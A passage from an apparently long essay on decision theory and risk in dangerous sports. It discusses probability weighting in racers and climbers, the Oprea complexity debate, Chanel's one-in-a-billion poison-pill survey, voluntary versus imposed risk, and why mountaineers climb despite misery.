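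For dangerous sport, the inequality from the start becomes $B > w(p)L$. With $L = 100$ and $p = 0.001$, the benefit must now exceed 0.84 instead of 0.1. For someone with forty good years ahead, one outing must be worth more than about four months of life, instead of about fifteen days. It would be wrong to multiply the dollar prices of a jump in the same way, because the 14.20 dollars per micromort came from people who presumably overweight small chances themselves. The ratio of weight to probability also keeps growing as the chance shrinks, which is relevant to people who refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

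Prospect theory also implies that people underweight very likely gains, such as the enjoyment of a day's climbing. Both effects should discourage people from climbing. If the theory is right about most people, those who take up dangerous sports must enjoy them a great deal, underestimate the danger, or weight small chances less heavily than other people do. Researchers can test the last explanation with gambles.

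### What the racers and climbers chose

Riddel and Kolstoe (2013), in *Heterogeneity in life-duration preferences*, ran this test on amateur car racers, technical rock climbers, scuba divers and a control group of students. They asked whether risk-takers have a risk-tolerant utility function or are less prone to overweight small chances. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV), where Riddel chaired the economics department, 500 volunteers took part. They imagined having a disease that would kill them within a year if untreated, and chose between treatments. In UNLV's example, treatment A gives a 95 per cent chance of living five more years and a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. Treatment B gives an even chance of living ten more years or dying within the year.

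If we count death within the year as zero, A offers 4.75 years on average and B offers 5. Someone who cares only about the average chooses B, and someone who is even slightly cautious chooses A.

Riddel and Kolstoe presented the gambles in multiple price lists. Such a list is a column of similar choices in which one option gets steadily better from row to row. The row where a person switches from one option to the other shows roughly where the two are equally good. From the switching points, the researchers fitted a model that has room for both explanations. The first part is a utility function for years of life with constant relative risk aversion, whose usual form is

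$$U(t) = \frac{t^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is 0, every year counts the same. When $r$ is positive, later years add less and the person is cautious. When $r$ is negative, the person prefers to gamble. The second part is probability weighting from cumulative prospect theory.

A single pair of treatments cannot separate the effect of $r$ from that of probability weighting. A person who takes the stated probabilities at face value is indifferent between A and B if $r$ is about 0.07. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting for gains moves the point of indifference only to about 0.08, so the choice helps to estimate $r$ but gives almost no information about weighting. Choices about treatments that seldom work give much more. A 1 per cent chance of forty more years adds less than five months on average, but with the 1992 exponent that chance is weighted as if it were 5.5 per cent, and the treatment looks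 better than two more years for certain. Riddel and Kolstoe call this overweighting of low probabilities "possibility bias".

They found the racers less prone to it than the students or the other athletes, and describe the racers as more rational for that reason. Rock climbers, women and older people were more prone to it, which would make them likely to spend too much on treatments with little chance of success. UNLV ranks the racers as the most willing to gamble with their lives, followed by the divers, the climbers and the control group.

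Of the groups in the study, racers come closest to treating probabilities as expected utility requires, which helps explain why they race. Suppose two people with the same tastes and beliefs would each get a benefit of 0.5 from a race with a 0.1 per cent chance of death, on a scale where the rest of life is worth 100. The one who takes the odds at face value needs a benefit of only 0.1, and so enters. The other weights the odds as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did, needs a benefit of 0.84, and stays away.

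If the climbers overweight a small chance of falling to their deaths as they overweight a small chance of a cure, the danger should put them off climbing more than it puts off students, yet they climb. We could suppose that they enjoy climbing enough to make up the difference, but if we put no limit on that enjoyment, $B$, we could explain any jump at any death rate. People who take risks in sport do not all handle probability in the same way. UNLV's summary, that the risk takers weighed their options more rationally than the control group, is true of the racers but not of the climbers.

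UNLV also reports that racers and divers benefit from the possibility of being killed, and that a safe hobby would not satisfy them. Choices between imaginary medical treatments might show that someone is willing to gamble with years of life, but they can't establish either claim, because neither treatment offers a thrill. Ebert and Durbach (2022) draw nearly the opposite conclusion, citing the study as evidence that adventure athletes are not necessarily more risk-seeking than other people in other settings. UNLV's ranking does not support this, since it puts all three sporting groups above the controls.

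All the choices were hypothetical, because nobody can award years of life as a prize. This matters less for comparing groups than for estimating how cautious anyone is, unless some groups took the exercise more seriously than others.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Some economists doubt that choices like these reveal preferences at all. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the computer paid the average of all the boxes, which for this set was exactly $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at anything other than its average is making a mistake.

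Oprea's subjects valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. They overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many. Economists usually attribute this pattern to probability weighting, but mirrors involve no probabilities. The people who showed the pattern most strongly with lotteries also showed it most strongly with mirrors. The main experiment and several variations, one with easier arithmetic, involved 673 people in all and gave similar results. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when something is hard to value.

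In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. The other quarter's typical valuations followed prospect theory for lotteries and were correct for mirrors. About 21 per cent of all subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. A later paper, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55 per cent valued 90 full boxes below 10 full boxes.

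Confused or careless answers can look like probability weighting even when people have no view about risk. People who answer at random on a scale from 0 to 25 dollars give an average of about 12.50. That is far too much for a 10 per cent chance of 25 dollars, which is worth 2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90 per cent chance, which is worth 22.50.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the critics relied on the median. Among the subjects who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still shows the pattern, and so do tests that do not depend on the mean. For example, if 60 people in 100 value a mirror correctly and the other 40 all err in the same direction, the mean shows an error but the median does not. But people who answer at random shift the mean more easily than the median, so the mean is weak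 evidence here. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that his paper rejects prospect theory. He regards the theory as a description of behaviour and asks where that behaviour comes from.

The critics have the better case about the people who understood the task. Wu also ran a simpler experiment in which people only chose between two options. They took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors, and random answers cannot explain this difference. However, Simonsohn and Oprea agree that measurement error can look like probability weighting in some designs and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to it.

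Riddel and Kolstoe also used price lists to study the climbers, and a group that answers its lists less carefully will seem to overweight small chances more. The racers may have been no more rational about risk than the climbers, and may only have read the lists more carefully. Researchers could check this by asking each group some of the questions twice and seeing how often the answers change, as Oprea did with two of his lotteries and two of his mirrors.

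Complexity might also be something people dislike for its own sake. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) keeps expected utility and subtracts a charge for how complicated a lottery seems:

$$V = EU - \lambda C$$

Here $C$ is an index of complexity and $\lambda$ is how much the person minds it. A negative $\lambda$ describes someone who prefers complicated gambles. If a certain million dollars counts as the simplest lottery, a person with a positive $\lambda$ could prefer A to B in Allais's first choice and D to C in his second, where both options are uncertain. On this view, the certain million attracts people partly because they don't have to think about it. A route up a cliff is much more complicated than any of these lotteries, and climbers seem to like that complexity.

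### Learning the odds from safe days

Riddel and Kolstoe told people the probabilities, but nobody tells a climber the chance that a particular hold will break, and she learns how dangerous climbing is mostly by climbing. People tend to overweight a small chance of a bad outcome when they read about it, but when they have to learn about it by trying the option repeatedly, they tend to choose as if the bad outcome were rarer than it is. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap, and Ralph Hertwig, Ido Erev and colleagues made it widely known in a 2004 paper. One of their examples is that parents who read about a rare side effect of a vaccine may worry about it more than doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing it.

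Small samples are part of the explanation. If an option has a 5 per cent chance of a loss each time, someone who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of never experiencing the loss. People also give more weight to recent experiences than to old ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent.

The gap should be widest for fatal dangers. In the laboratory, a few unlucky subjects meet the rare loss early and avoid that option afterwards. A climber who dies can't learn from it, and a veteran may have had hundreds of safe days. She does learn from close calls and from what happens to her friends, but if experience affects her as it does laboratory subjects, she may overweight a 0.1 per cent chance on a printed list and underweight it on rock. That would resolve the puzzle of the climbers, but it would not explain why the racers, who have also had many safe days, handled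 the lists differently.

There is little direct evidence about veterans. A podcast from the financial company Charles Schwab tells of a climber, Jeff Elison, who was frightened of falling when he started at 16 and now falls hundreds of times a year without much concern. He has learned, correctly, that these falls are relatively safe because his rope catches him. His calm would be a mistake only if he felt it about falls that the rope might not hold.

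*Risks Seem Low While Climbing High* asked indoor climbers with one to 45 years of experience to rate the risk of their sport at several points during a session. When the researchers included experience in the analysis, neither experience nor time significantly affected the ratings. So the study does not show that more experienced climbers think climbing is safer, although an analysis with 16 parameters could easily miss a moderate effect. Ratings of risk may also not reflect how people act.

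Some better evidence comes from what people do after an accident. In the interviews for *A Qualitative Approach on Motives and Aspects of Risks in Freeriding*, people who ski or snowboard away from prepared runs said they changed their behaviour after an accident or a close call, their own or someone else's. A skier who already expected a close call about once in 500 days should not change much when one comes. If she becomes far more careful for the rest of the season and then gradually relaxes, she is probably giving recent events too much weight. The interviews do not show how long the caution lasted, and some skiers may have learned something specific, such as that they had misread a slope.

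As with the jumpers, a veteran who sincerely underestimates the danger may still be maximising expected utility. Underweighting a risk because of experience is evidence against expected utility theory only if she can state the risk correctly but acts as though it were smaller.

### One trait or several?

All of these experiments use questions about one kind of risk to learn about another. This works best if people have a general tolerance for risk that holds across money, medicine and mountaineering.

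Psychologists have good reason to doubt that people are equally willing to take risks in every part of life. In 2002 Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire with separate scales for financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The students who took it were not consistently bold or cautious across the five domains. Weber and colleagues also asked how risky and how beneficial each activity seemed. The differences between domains were associated with these judgements rather than with how the students felt about the risks they perceived. In terms of the inequality, someone who climbs but won't gamble may see more benefit in climbing.

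Renato Frey and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2017, in which 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk taking. People's descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with their choices in paid gambles. The self-descriptions did share a general factor, which was stable over six months and related to risky activities in real life, such as smoking. So people may well have a general willingness to take risks, but choices between money gambles are a poor way to measure it. Similarly, in *Hedonic Risk Preference Associated with High-Risk Behaviors under COVID-19 Pandemic*, a much smaller study of 98 Japanese medical students, willingness to gamble with money had no significant correlation with general willingness to take risks.

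General questions also have a weakness, since people may have quite different risks in mind when they answer. Someone who calls herself a risk taker may mean that she left a safe job. *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* collected 4,380 risky choices that people reported from their own lives. The most common were whether to accept a new job and whether to quit one, followed by investing money and driving a car.

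A different explanation for the weak correlations is that researchers have measured the wrong feature of the utility function. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) studied 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools. Each pupil chose between a certain payment and a gamble with two equally likely prizes, beginning with 70 units of play money against a gamble on 0 or 140. If the pupil took the certain payment, the next offer was lower, and if not, it was higher. Eighteen such choices gave a rough utility curve for each pupil, who could win real money at the end. Because the two prizes were always equally likely, probability weighting could do little to distort the results.

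Risk aversion means that the utility curve bends downwards, so its second derivative is negative. Schneider and Sutter also measured prudence, a positive third derivative, and temperance, a negative fourth. A prudent person who must face a gamble prefers to face it when she is otherwise well off. For example, a prudent climber who may gain or lose an hour with equal chance would rather this happened on a day with plenty of daylight than on a day with little. A temperate person prefers to face two unrelated gambles separately, so she would not want both on the same day.

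Prudence was strongly related to the pupils' health behaviour, especially compulsive smartphone use, but also smoking, drinking and being overweight. Risk aversion was unrelated to it, so without measuring prudence the researchers would have concluded that attitudes to risk had nothing to do with these habits. They also found that the usual survey question about willingness to take risks predicts behaviour partly because the answers reflect prudence and temperance.

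All three properties belong to an ordinary utility function, so the results are compatible with expected utility. The results also weaken any argument that climbers have normal attitudes to risk because they show normal risk aversion in money gambles, since a climber could be as risk-averse as her neighbour but much less prudent. These data don't show whether climbers are less prudent, because the pupils reported on phones, savings and cigarettes, not dangerous sport.

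Climbers might also differ from other people mainly in how much they like climbing. *Risks deter but pleasures allure* found something similar with alcohol. Problem drinkers rated the pleasure of a weekend of binge drinking at 2.79 on average, compared with 1.90 for other people, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how risky they thought it was. If climbing is like that, gambles over money or medical treatment will not distinguish climbers from other people, because those gambles don't involve climbing.

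## Refusing a one-in-a-billion chance of death

Participants in Riddel and Kolstoe's study had to imagine that they were already dying when they chose between treatments. A healthy person who takes up climbing adds a small danger to a life that was going well. In February 1998 the French economist Olivier Chanel asked his colleagues whether they would accept an added danger for money, one far smaller than any in sport.

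### One pill in a billion

Chanel's colleagues worked at a research centre for quantitative economics. He emailed them and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which contained a lethal poison. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive a million francs, tax-free. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, report that 33 of the 64 people who replied refused. They give the sum as 220,000 dollars. (At the 1998 exchange rate it was nearer 170,000, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

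A person who maximises expected utility refuses if the benefit is smaller than $pL$. If we measure both sides in dollars, refusing implies

$$L > \frac{220{,}000}{10^{-9}} = 220 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

This is several times the world's output in 1998. Chanel and Chichilnisky compare it with the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life, which range from 1.7 to 7 million dollars. At the US Department of Transportation's rate of 14.20 dollars per micromort, avoiding the risk from one pill is worth about 1.4 cents.

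Chanel repeated the question in January 2009. He reached 57 of the original 64 and added 63 newer colleagues, and 77 of the 120 refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, 12 had changed from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these 15 had had a child since 1998. One explained that they now had two children and did not want any additional risk, however tiny. A maximiser might well become more cautious after having children, because $L$ goes up, but $L$ would have had to rise past 220 trillion dollars for a maximiser to refuse.

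### The risks that refusers already take

A chance of one in a billion is a thousandth of a micromort. The average person in the UK has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an accident on any given day, according to the figure Ebert and Durbach (2022) gave survey participants in *Expert and lay judgements of danger and recklessness in adventure sports*. At that rate, swallowing the pill is as dangerous as 86 seconds of ordinary life. Chanel's colleagues took about five minutes to answer his email, which at the average rate carries more than three times the risk of the pill, although a desk is probably safer than the average place.

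| Activity | Pills with the same risk of death |
|---|---|
| One day in the UK, all accidents | 1,000 |
| One skydive, US, 2016–2025 | 4,300 |
| One day's ski tour, at 1 in 160,000 | 6,250 |
| One year of motor vehicle risk, at Howard's rate | 270,000 |
| One BASE jump, Kjerag | 400,000 |

The rate for ski touring comes from the same surveys, which used it as a realistic figure for a single outing.

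These comparisons allow a test that does not depend on how much anyone values life. Suppose a woman refuses the pill but drives every day. Howard's rate for motor vehicles is about 0.74 micromorts a day, or 740 pills. If $U(M)$ is what the money is worth to her and $D$ is what a day's driving is worth, her refusal implies that $U(M) < 10^{-9}L$, and her driving implies that $D > 740 \times 10^{-9}L$. It follows that

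$$D > 740\,U(M)$$

If she is consistent, she would turn down an offer of 220,000 dollars to leave the car at home for a day, which hardly anyone would do. A refuser who goes ski touring would have to value one outing more than 6,250 times as much as the money she refused. We can check whether drivers have a large $B$ by asking them, and few do.

One possible defence is that money loses value as people get more of it. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, point out that the figure of 220 trillion dollars treats every dollar as equally valuable. They try a utility function that flattens quickly,

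$$u(x) = -e^{-\gamma x}$$

where $x$ is the person's wealth, including the money value of being alive, and a higher $\gamma$ means more risk aversion. With $\gamma = 10^{-4.86}$, someone who values her life at only 1.7 million dollars would be indifferent to the pill. To check that such functions are realistic, Blasco and Chichilnisky apply one with $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ to a coin toss that pays 100 or 200 dollars. It values the toss at 149.98 dollars, which is reasonable.

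However, that toss is too small to reveal the problem, for the reason Rabin gave. A person with $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ would refuse an even chance of losing 70,000 dollars or winning any sum, even a billion. The function doesn't help with the driver either. At the higher $\gamma$, 220,000 dollars already gives 95 per cent of the utility that unlimited money would give. A day's driving would have to be worth 740 times as much as that, so no amount of money could persuade her to take the bus.

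### What it would take to break continuity

The continuity axiom implies that a person will accept a small enough chance of death in exchange for more money, but it does not specify how small. A person who refuses a one-in-a-billion chance but accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance does not violate the axiom. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's function, someone with $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ who values her life at 2 million dollars would swallow the pill. Someone with $\gamma = 10^{-4.8}$ and the same value of life would refuse unless the heap held nearly two trillion pills.

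A person breaks the axiom only by refusing at every chance of death above zero. No experiment can prove that someone would, because the experimenter can always lower the chance by adding more pills. Blasco and Chichilnisky state that some of Chanel's colleagues would have refused whatever the odds, but they don't say how many, and the email named only one probability. The parent of two who wanted no additional risk may have been one of them. Four others plainly were not, since three said the amount was not big enough and the fourth would have accepted if close to absolute poverty.

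The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed the same problem in 1966. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. The continuity axiom implies that they should accept some tiny chance of death to get five cents instead of two. Arrow conceded that this might sound "outrageous at first blush". If preventing a death is worth 5.5 million dollars, the extra three cents should compensate for taking more than five pills that each carry a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

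Arrow used a version of the axiom called monotone continuity. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands tails. This could take more than 10 tosses, more than 20, or more than 30. The probability falls towards zero as the number rises, and 30 heads in a row is about as unlikely as picking the lethal pill. Now consider a gamble that pays someone five cents unless the coin starts with a certain number of heads in a row, in which case she dies. If she prefers five cents to two, the axiom requires her to prefer this gamble to a sure two cents, provided the run of heads is long enough.

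People seem to behave as Arrow's continuity axiom requires when nobody mentions death. Someone who crosses a road to buy slightly cheaper milk accepts a small chance of death to save a few cents. If she refused every such trade, she could not cross the road for milk, let alone climb. Assuming that people violate the axiom would therefore explain why they refuse the pill, but it would make their other choices much harder to explain.

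### A separate term for catastrophe

Graciela Chichilnisky, an economist at Columbia University, keeps expected utility and adds a second term that depends only on rare, extreme events. In outline, her criterion is

$$W = \lambda\,EU + (1-\lambda)\,C$$

Here $C$ is the catastrophe term and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on expected utility. In the full mathematical version, $C$ comes from a measure that puts all its weight on rare events and does not shrink as their probability shrinks. Chichilnisky derives the formula from axioms that replace monotone continuity with a requirement that rare events can affect how a person ranks gambles, however improbable those events are. Chanel and Chichilnisky explain that when there are only a few possible outcomes, the rule is similar to a mix of expected utility and maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

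Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the criterion to the pill. They count life as worth $l$ dollars and the reward as $r$, and they assume that a person who dies still leaves the reward behind. The value of taking the pill is then

$$W = \lambda\left[pr + (1-p)(l+r)\right] + (1-\lambda)r = r + \lambda(1-p)l$$

The person accepts if this is more than $l$, the value of refusing. As $p$ approaches zero, the condition becomes $\lambda > 1 - r/l$. With a life worth 3 million dollars and a reward of 220,000 dollars, the threshold is about 0.927. Someone whose $\lambda$ is 0.92 refuses the 220,000 dollars however many pills are in the heap, but she would accept anything above 240,000 dollars if the chance of death were small enough. This is an advantage of the criterion, because it fits the people who complained about the amount.

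The criterion fits less well in other ways. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 instead of 0.92, the person accepts any chance of death up to almost 2.5 per cent. She would need a $\lambda$ within about a billionth of the threshold to refuse at one in a billion but accept at one in a trillion. So under this criterion, almost everyone either refuses at any odds or accepts very large risks.

A more serious difficulty is that Blasco and Chichilnisky compare the pill with a life with no other danger. A person who refuses may still die on the way home. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, so in the simple version of the rule the catastrophe term no longer favours refusing, and she should take the money. The full version avoids this result if the extra weight falls on poisoned pills and not on road accidents. But someone who can choose which rare events get the extra weight can make the rule fit almost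 any pattern of choices.

Chanel and Chichilnisky also have evidence that does not involve pills. In *The influence of fear in decisions* (2009), they asked 50 students to imagine that kidnappers had locked them in a room with nothing to do. They first measured how bad each student found detentions of different lengths and how the student weighted probabilities. They then introduced a 40-year detention and asked what chance of it would be as bad as a shorter detention for certain. All the students' answers had fitted expected utility or a version of it with probability weighting until then, but 52 per cent now gave answers that fitted neither.

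Here the students named the probabilities themselves, so a number with nine zeros can't have confused them. But the predicted answers depend on how bad each student should find 40 years of detention, given their views on shorter detentions. A student who finds 40 years much worse than her earlier answers suggested could give a different answer from the predicted one and still be maximising expected utility.

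### Simpler reasons to refuse

People might refuse the pill because they suspect a trick when a stranger offers them a fortune to swallow it. But at 14.20 dollars per micromort, a person would have to put her chance of dying at about 1.5 per cent, or 15 million times the stated odds, before 220,000 dollars stopped being enough. This is a rough figure, because the rate is only meant for small risks. Chanel's colleagues worked in quantitative economics, so they probably didn't distrust the stated odds that much, though one or two may have.

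Dread is also too weak to explain the refusal if it works as it does in other studies. Chanel and Chichilnisky cite research by Chilton and colleagues, who put the contribution of dread to the value of preventing a death at 18 or 19 per cent for road accidents and at 97 or 98 per cent for rail accidents and fires in public places. Even if dread made a death by poison 50 times as bad as an ordinary one, the price of the pill would rise only from 1.4 cents to 71 cents. Probability weighting would at most bring the price to about nine dollars. A person might still refuse because swallowing the pill would be horrible in itself, whatever the odds. Expected utility theory can include that horror if there is evidence for it other than the refusal.

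The question was also hypothetical, so nobody gave up 220,000 dollars by refusing. Chanel and Chichilnisky reply that their colleagues had no reason to lie and that a review of 74 experiments found that payment rarely changed average performance. But an imaginary offer lets people answer on principle. In 2009 Chanel asked people to rate from 0 to 5 how much various factors had influenced their answer. Their opinion about this type of question had the highest average rating, 2.15, ahead of their perception of the probability at 2.01 and their family situation at 1.83.

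People might also understand the probability but ignore it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect: when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react to the possibility and pay little attention to how likely it is. Chanel's colleagues could have done the sums, since 84 per cent had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. But people's answers to surveys about tiny risks often hardly vary with the size of the risk. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the risks may be too small to mean anything to respondents, so their answers may not reflect their preferences.

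Neglect is the best of these explanations because it accounts for the driving as well as the refusal. People don't describe a drive to the shops as a gamble with death, so they treat its risk as zero. The email did describe the pill that way, so many recipients treated its risk as simply a chance of dying. One of the three people who changed from no to yes wrote of taking much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward. This person decided that their first answer had been a mistake, as Savage did after he set out Allais's lotteries in a table.

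Researchers could test the explanation by asking the same people whether they would take a pill from a heap of a billion, take one from a heap of a trillion, and go on a two-minute drive, each for the same money. People who refuse the pills in both cases but accept the drive are reacting to how the risk is described. People who refuse all three have consistent preferences, but acting on them would make everyday travel difficult.

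### Does choosing a danger make it acceptable?

Taking the pill is as voluntary as climbing, because anyone can decline it, so voluntariness alone can't explain why someone would refuse the pill but go climbing. It might still explain why people accept more danger in sport than from a factory or a power station.

The best-known estimate of this difference comes from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who concluded in Science in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Starr applied revealed preference to a whole society. He assumed that people had arrived by trial and error at a balance of risk and benefit they found acceptable, and that accident statistics would show it.

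For each activity he calculated deaths per person per hour of exposure and a yearly benefit in dollars. For voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and private flying, he took the benefit to be what the average participant spent. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he used the activity's contribution to a person's income. In both groups the risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, but at the same level of benefit, the voluntary activities were about a thousand times riskier.

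Measuring risk per hour makes a large difference to the comparison. Suppose skiing carries one micromort an hour and a nearby factory carries a thousandth of that. Someone who skis for 20 hours a year accepts 20 micromorts. She lives near the factory for all 8,760 hours of the year, so it exposes her to nearly nine. The voluntary risk is a thousand times greater per hour, but only a little more than twice as great per year.

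Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found his results too sensitive to his assumptions and his handling of the figures. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned the idea that people accept the risks they live with. In 1978 they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought that most of the current risks were unacceptably high. If their answers reflected their real views, accident statistics show the level of risk people put up with, which may be well above the level they find acceptable.

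Slovic and his colleagues also found that voluntary risks tend to differ from involuntary ones in other ways. People often see the risks they choose as familiar and under their control, and the risks others impose on them as dreadful or likely to kill many people at once. Skiing and nuclear power differ in all these ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of choice.

We should also expect a gap even if choice has no effect on how bad a danger seems, because the people who ski are those with a large $B$, while an imposed risk also falls on people with no $B$ at all. Suppose one person in ten in a town would accept 1,000 micromorts for a day's skiing and the rest would accept none. Every skier would then accept 1,000 micromorts, but most of the town would fiercely oppose a plan to make everyone ski. This would happen even if nobody disliked imposed risks as such. People may have good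 moral reasons to object to imposed risks, as Cranor argues, but Starr's figures do not measure how strong those reasons are.

### How outsiders judge a climber

In *Gratuitous risk*, Philip Ebert and colleagues compared sports that are all voluntary. They gave each of 2,060 people in the UK one short description of someone planning a day of sport, and asked them to rate the danger and the recklessness from 1 to 9. One description was of Steve, a fit and experienced ski tourer who had heard that about one in 160,000 skiers died on his chosen descent. The others were of a runner, a golfer, a hill-walker, a surfer and a rock climber facing the same death rate.

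Respondents judged ski touring and rock climbing the most dangerous and golf the least, though the stated chance of death was the same for each. They rated the climber, the ski tourer and the surfer as the most reckless. When Ebert and colleagues asked whether the person should pay more for life insurance, 59 per cent said yes for the adventure sports and 22 per cent for the others.

They also raised the stated death rate for some of the ski tourers a hundredfold, to one in 1,600. The average danger rating rose only from 4.22 to 4.48, which could have been due to chance. The average extra premium recommended rose from £99 to £112, though an insurer would need about a hundred times as much to cover the added deaths. By contrast, respondents thought Steve was clearly more reckless if he had two young children and less so if he was skiing for a cancer charity. They were judging whether he had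 a good enough reason to go, with little regard for the odds.

This resembles the refusals of the pill. *Gratuitous risk* is about sport, but its normic notion of risk may explain both. On this notion, an activity is risky if a bad outcome would need no special explanation. A mountaineer's death from rockfall, though rare, would need none, whereas the death of a healthy runner would. If Chanel's colleagues thought like this, the number of pills in the heap would not matter, because the email had already explained how a person who swallowed the lethal one would die.

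Ebert and Durbach showed four of the descriptions to 362 experienced skiers, whom they recruited through a survey for the Scottish avalanche service. The skiers found Steve much less reckless than people with no skiing experience did, rating him 1.85 compared with 3.23. They paid more attention to the death rate, and the hundredfold increase raised their danger rating from 3.41 to 4.25, but they ignored the charity. They rated a skier with little experience 3.28 for recklessness, well above the 2.34 they gave an expert facing a hundred times the stated risk.

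Ebert and Durbach see this as evidence that people who do adventure sports respond rationally to danger. The skiers did better than the public, but a hundredfold increase in the death rate still changed their ratings by less than one point out of nine. The study's design may partly explain why the change was so small. Someone who saw a single death rate could compare it only with the daily risk in the introduction, and people who saw both rates might have rated them further apart. The skiers were also rating somebody else's outing, which doesn't show what they would do themselves.

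### Is the danger of sport a near-mode risk?

Perhaps people ignore probabilities when a danger sounds abstract, as with the imaginary offer of the pill, but think differently when it is in front of them, as it is for a climber on a rock face. Hanson's distinction between near and far mode suggests that a climber in near mode attends to the next hold and the weather and stops thinking about the small chance of death.

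Hanson's own list, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, suggests the opposite. It puts "desirable risk-taking acts" in far mode, so we would expect the climber to be bolder at home than at the foot of the wall.

The list comes from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. Their *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) describes distance in time, in space, between people and in hypotheticality, which is how far something is from being real.

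Michael Sagristano, Trope and Liberman applied the theory to gambling in 2002. They asked people to consider bets that they would play soon or some months later. The size of the prize mattered more for the distant bets, and the chance of winning mattered more for the near ones. A 90 per cent chance of 10 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of 90 dollars are both worth nine dollars on average, but by this finding the first should look better for a bet played today and the second for a bet months away.

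A climb could resemble either of these bets. An attempt on a famous route that will probably fail is like the 10 per cent bet, and it should appeal more when it is far off. A day on a familiar cliff offers a modest pleasure that is almost certain, with a tiny chance of death. Someone who attends mainly to the odds might find that day more attractive when it is near. Both count as "risk-taking", so we can't use Hanson's list to predict what a climber will do. Sagristano and colleagues also did not study physical danger.

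The theory also makes no clear prediction about the pill. A hypothetical offer is distant, so people should think more about the outcomes than the odds. They should accept if they focus on the money and refuse if they focus on death. About half of Chanel's colleagues accepted and about half refused.

Everyday experience gives the near-mode explanation some support. When Hanson argued on his blog that people usually strike a good balance in near mode, a reader objected that people drive home drunk and have unprotected sex when the choice is immediate, but plan ahead to avoid both, for example by giving someone else their car keys. These are good examples of people neglecting a harm that is only probable, but they also involve temptation. An impatient person would behave the same way whether or not she thought more concretely about what was close.

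There are also doubts about construal-level theory itself. In 2014 Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić repeated experiments on distance and moral judgement and did not find the effects the theory predicts. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues published a large review of earlier studies and found medium-sized effects. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the effects and the evidence for them. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, organised four tests across many laboratories, including a repeat of one of Liberman and Trope's original experiments from 1998. Those tests concern how abstractly people think, which bears only indirectly on how they gamble.

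A direct test would be to ask climbers at home how much risk they would accept on a particular route, and then ask them again at the foot of it, with the same information about the rock and the weather. Accepting more risk at the foot would support the near-mode explanation, and accepting less would support Hanson's list. Fear would complicate either result, because a climber who feels sick looking up at a wall has a new reason to go home, even if she has learned nothing about her chances.

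## Mountaineering: wanting what is not enjoyed

Climbing a high mountain is unpleasant in many ways, and fear at the foot of a wall is only one of them. In *A Plea for Risk*, Ebert and Robertson (2013) used a study of deaths on Denali, the highest peak in North America, to calculate a death rate of about 6.3 per million hours of exposure. At that rate, three weeks on the mountain carry about 3,200 micromorts, as much as eight BASE jumps from Kjerag. At 14.20 dollars per micromort, the risk costs about 45,000 dollars. BASE jumpers can at least say that jumping is thrilling, but many mountaineers write that they were miserable for most of the trip.

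### Loewenstein's argument

The economist George Loewenstein, a keen climber, saw this as a problem for his profession. *Because It Is There* (Loewenstein, 1999) takes its evidence from books by mountaineers and its title from George Mallory's reply when a journalist asked why he wanted to climb Everest.

Economists usually think utility comes from consumption, meaning things that please the senses and the wealth that pays for them. Climbers describe cold, fear, pain and long days of boredom. *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* (Cole, 2013), a summary for market researchers of Loewenstein's argument, adds frostbite, hunger, snow-blindness and altitude sickness. If these accounts are accurate, climbing is not pleasant consumption, even apart from the risk.

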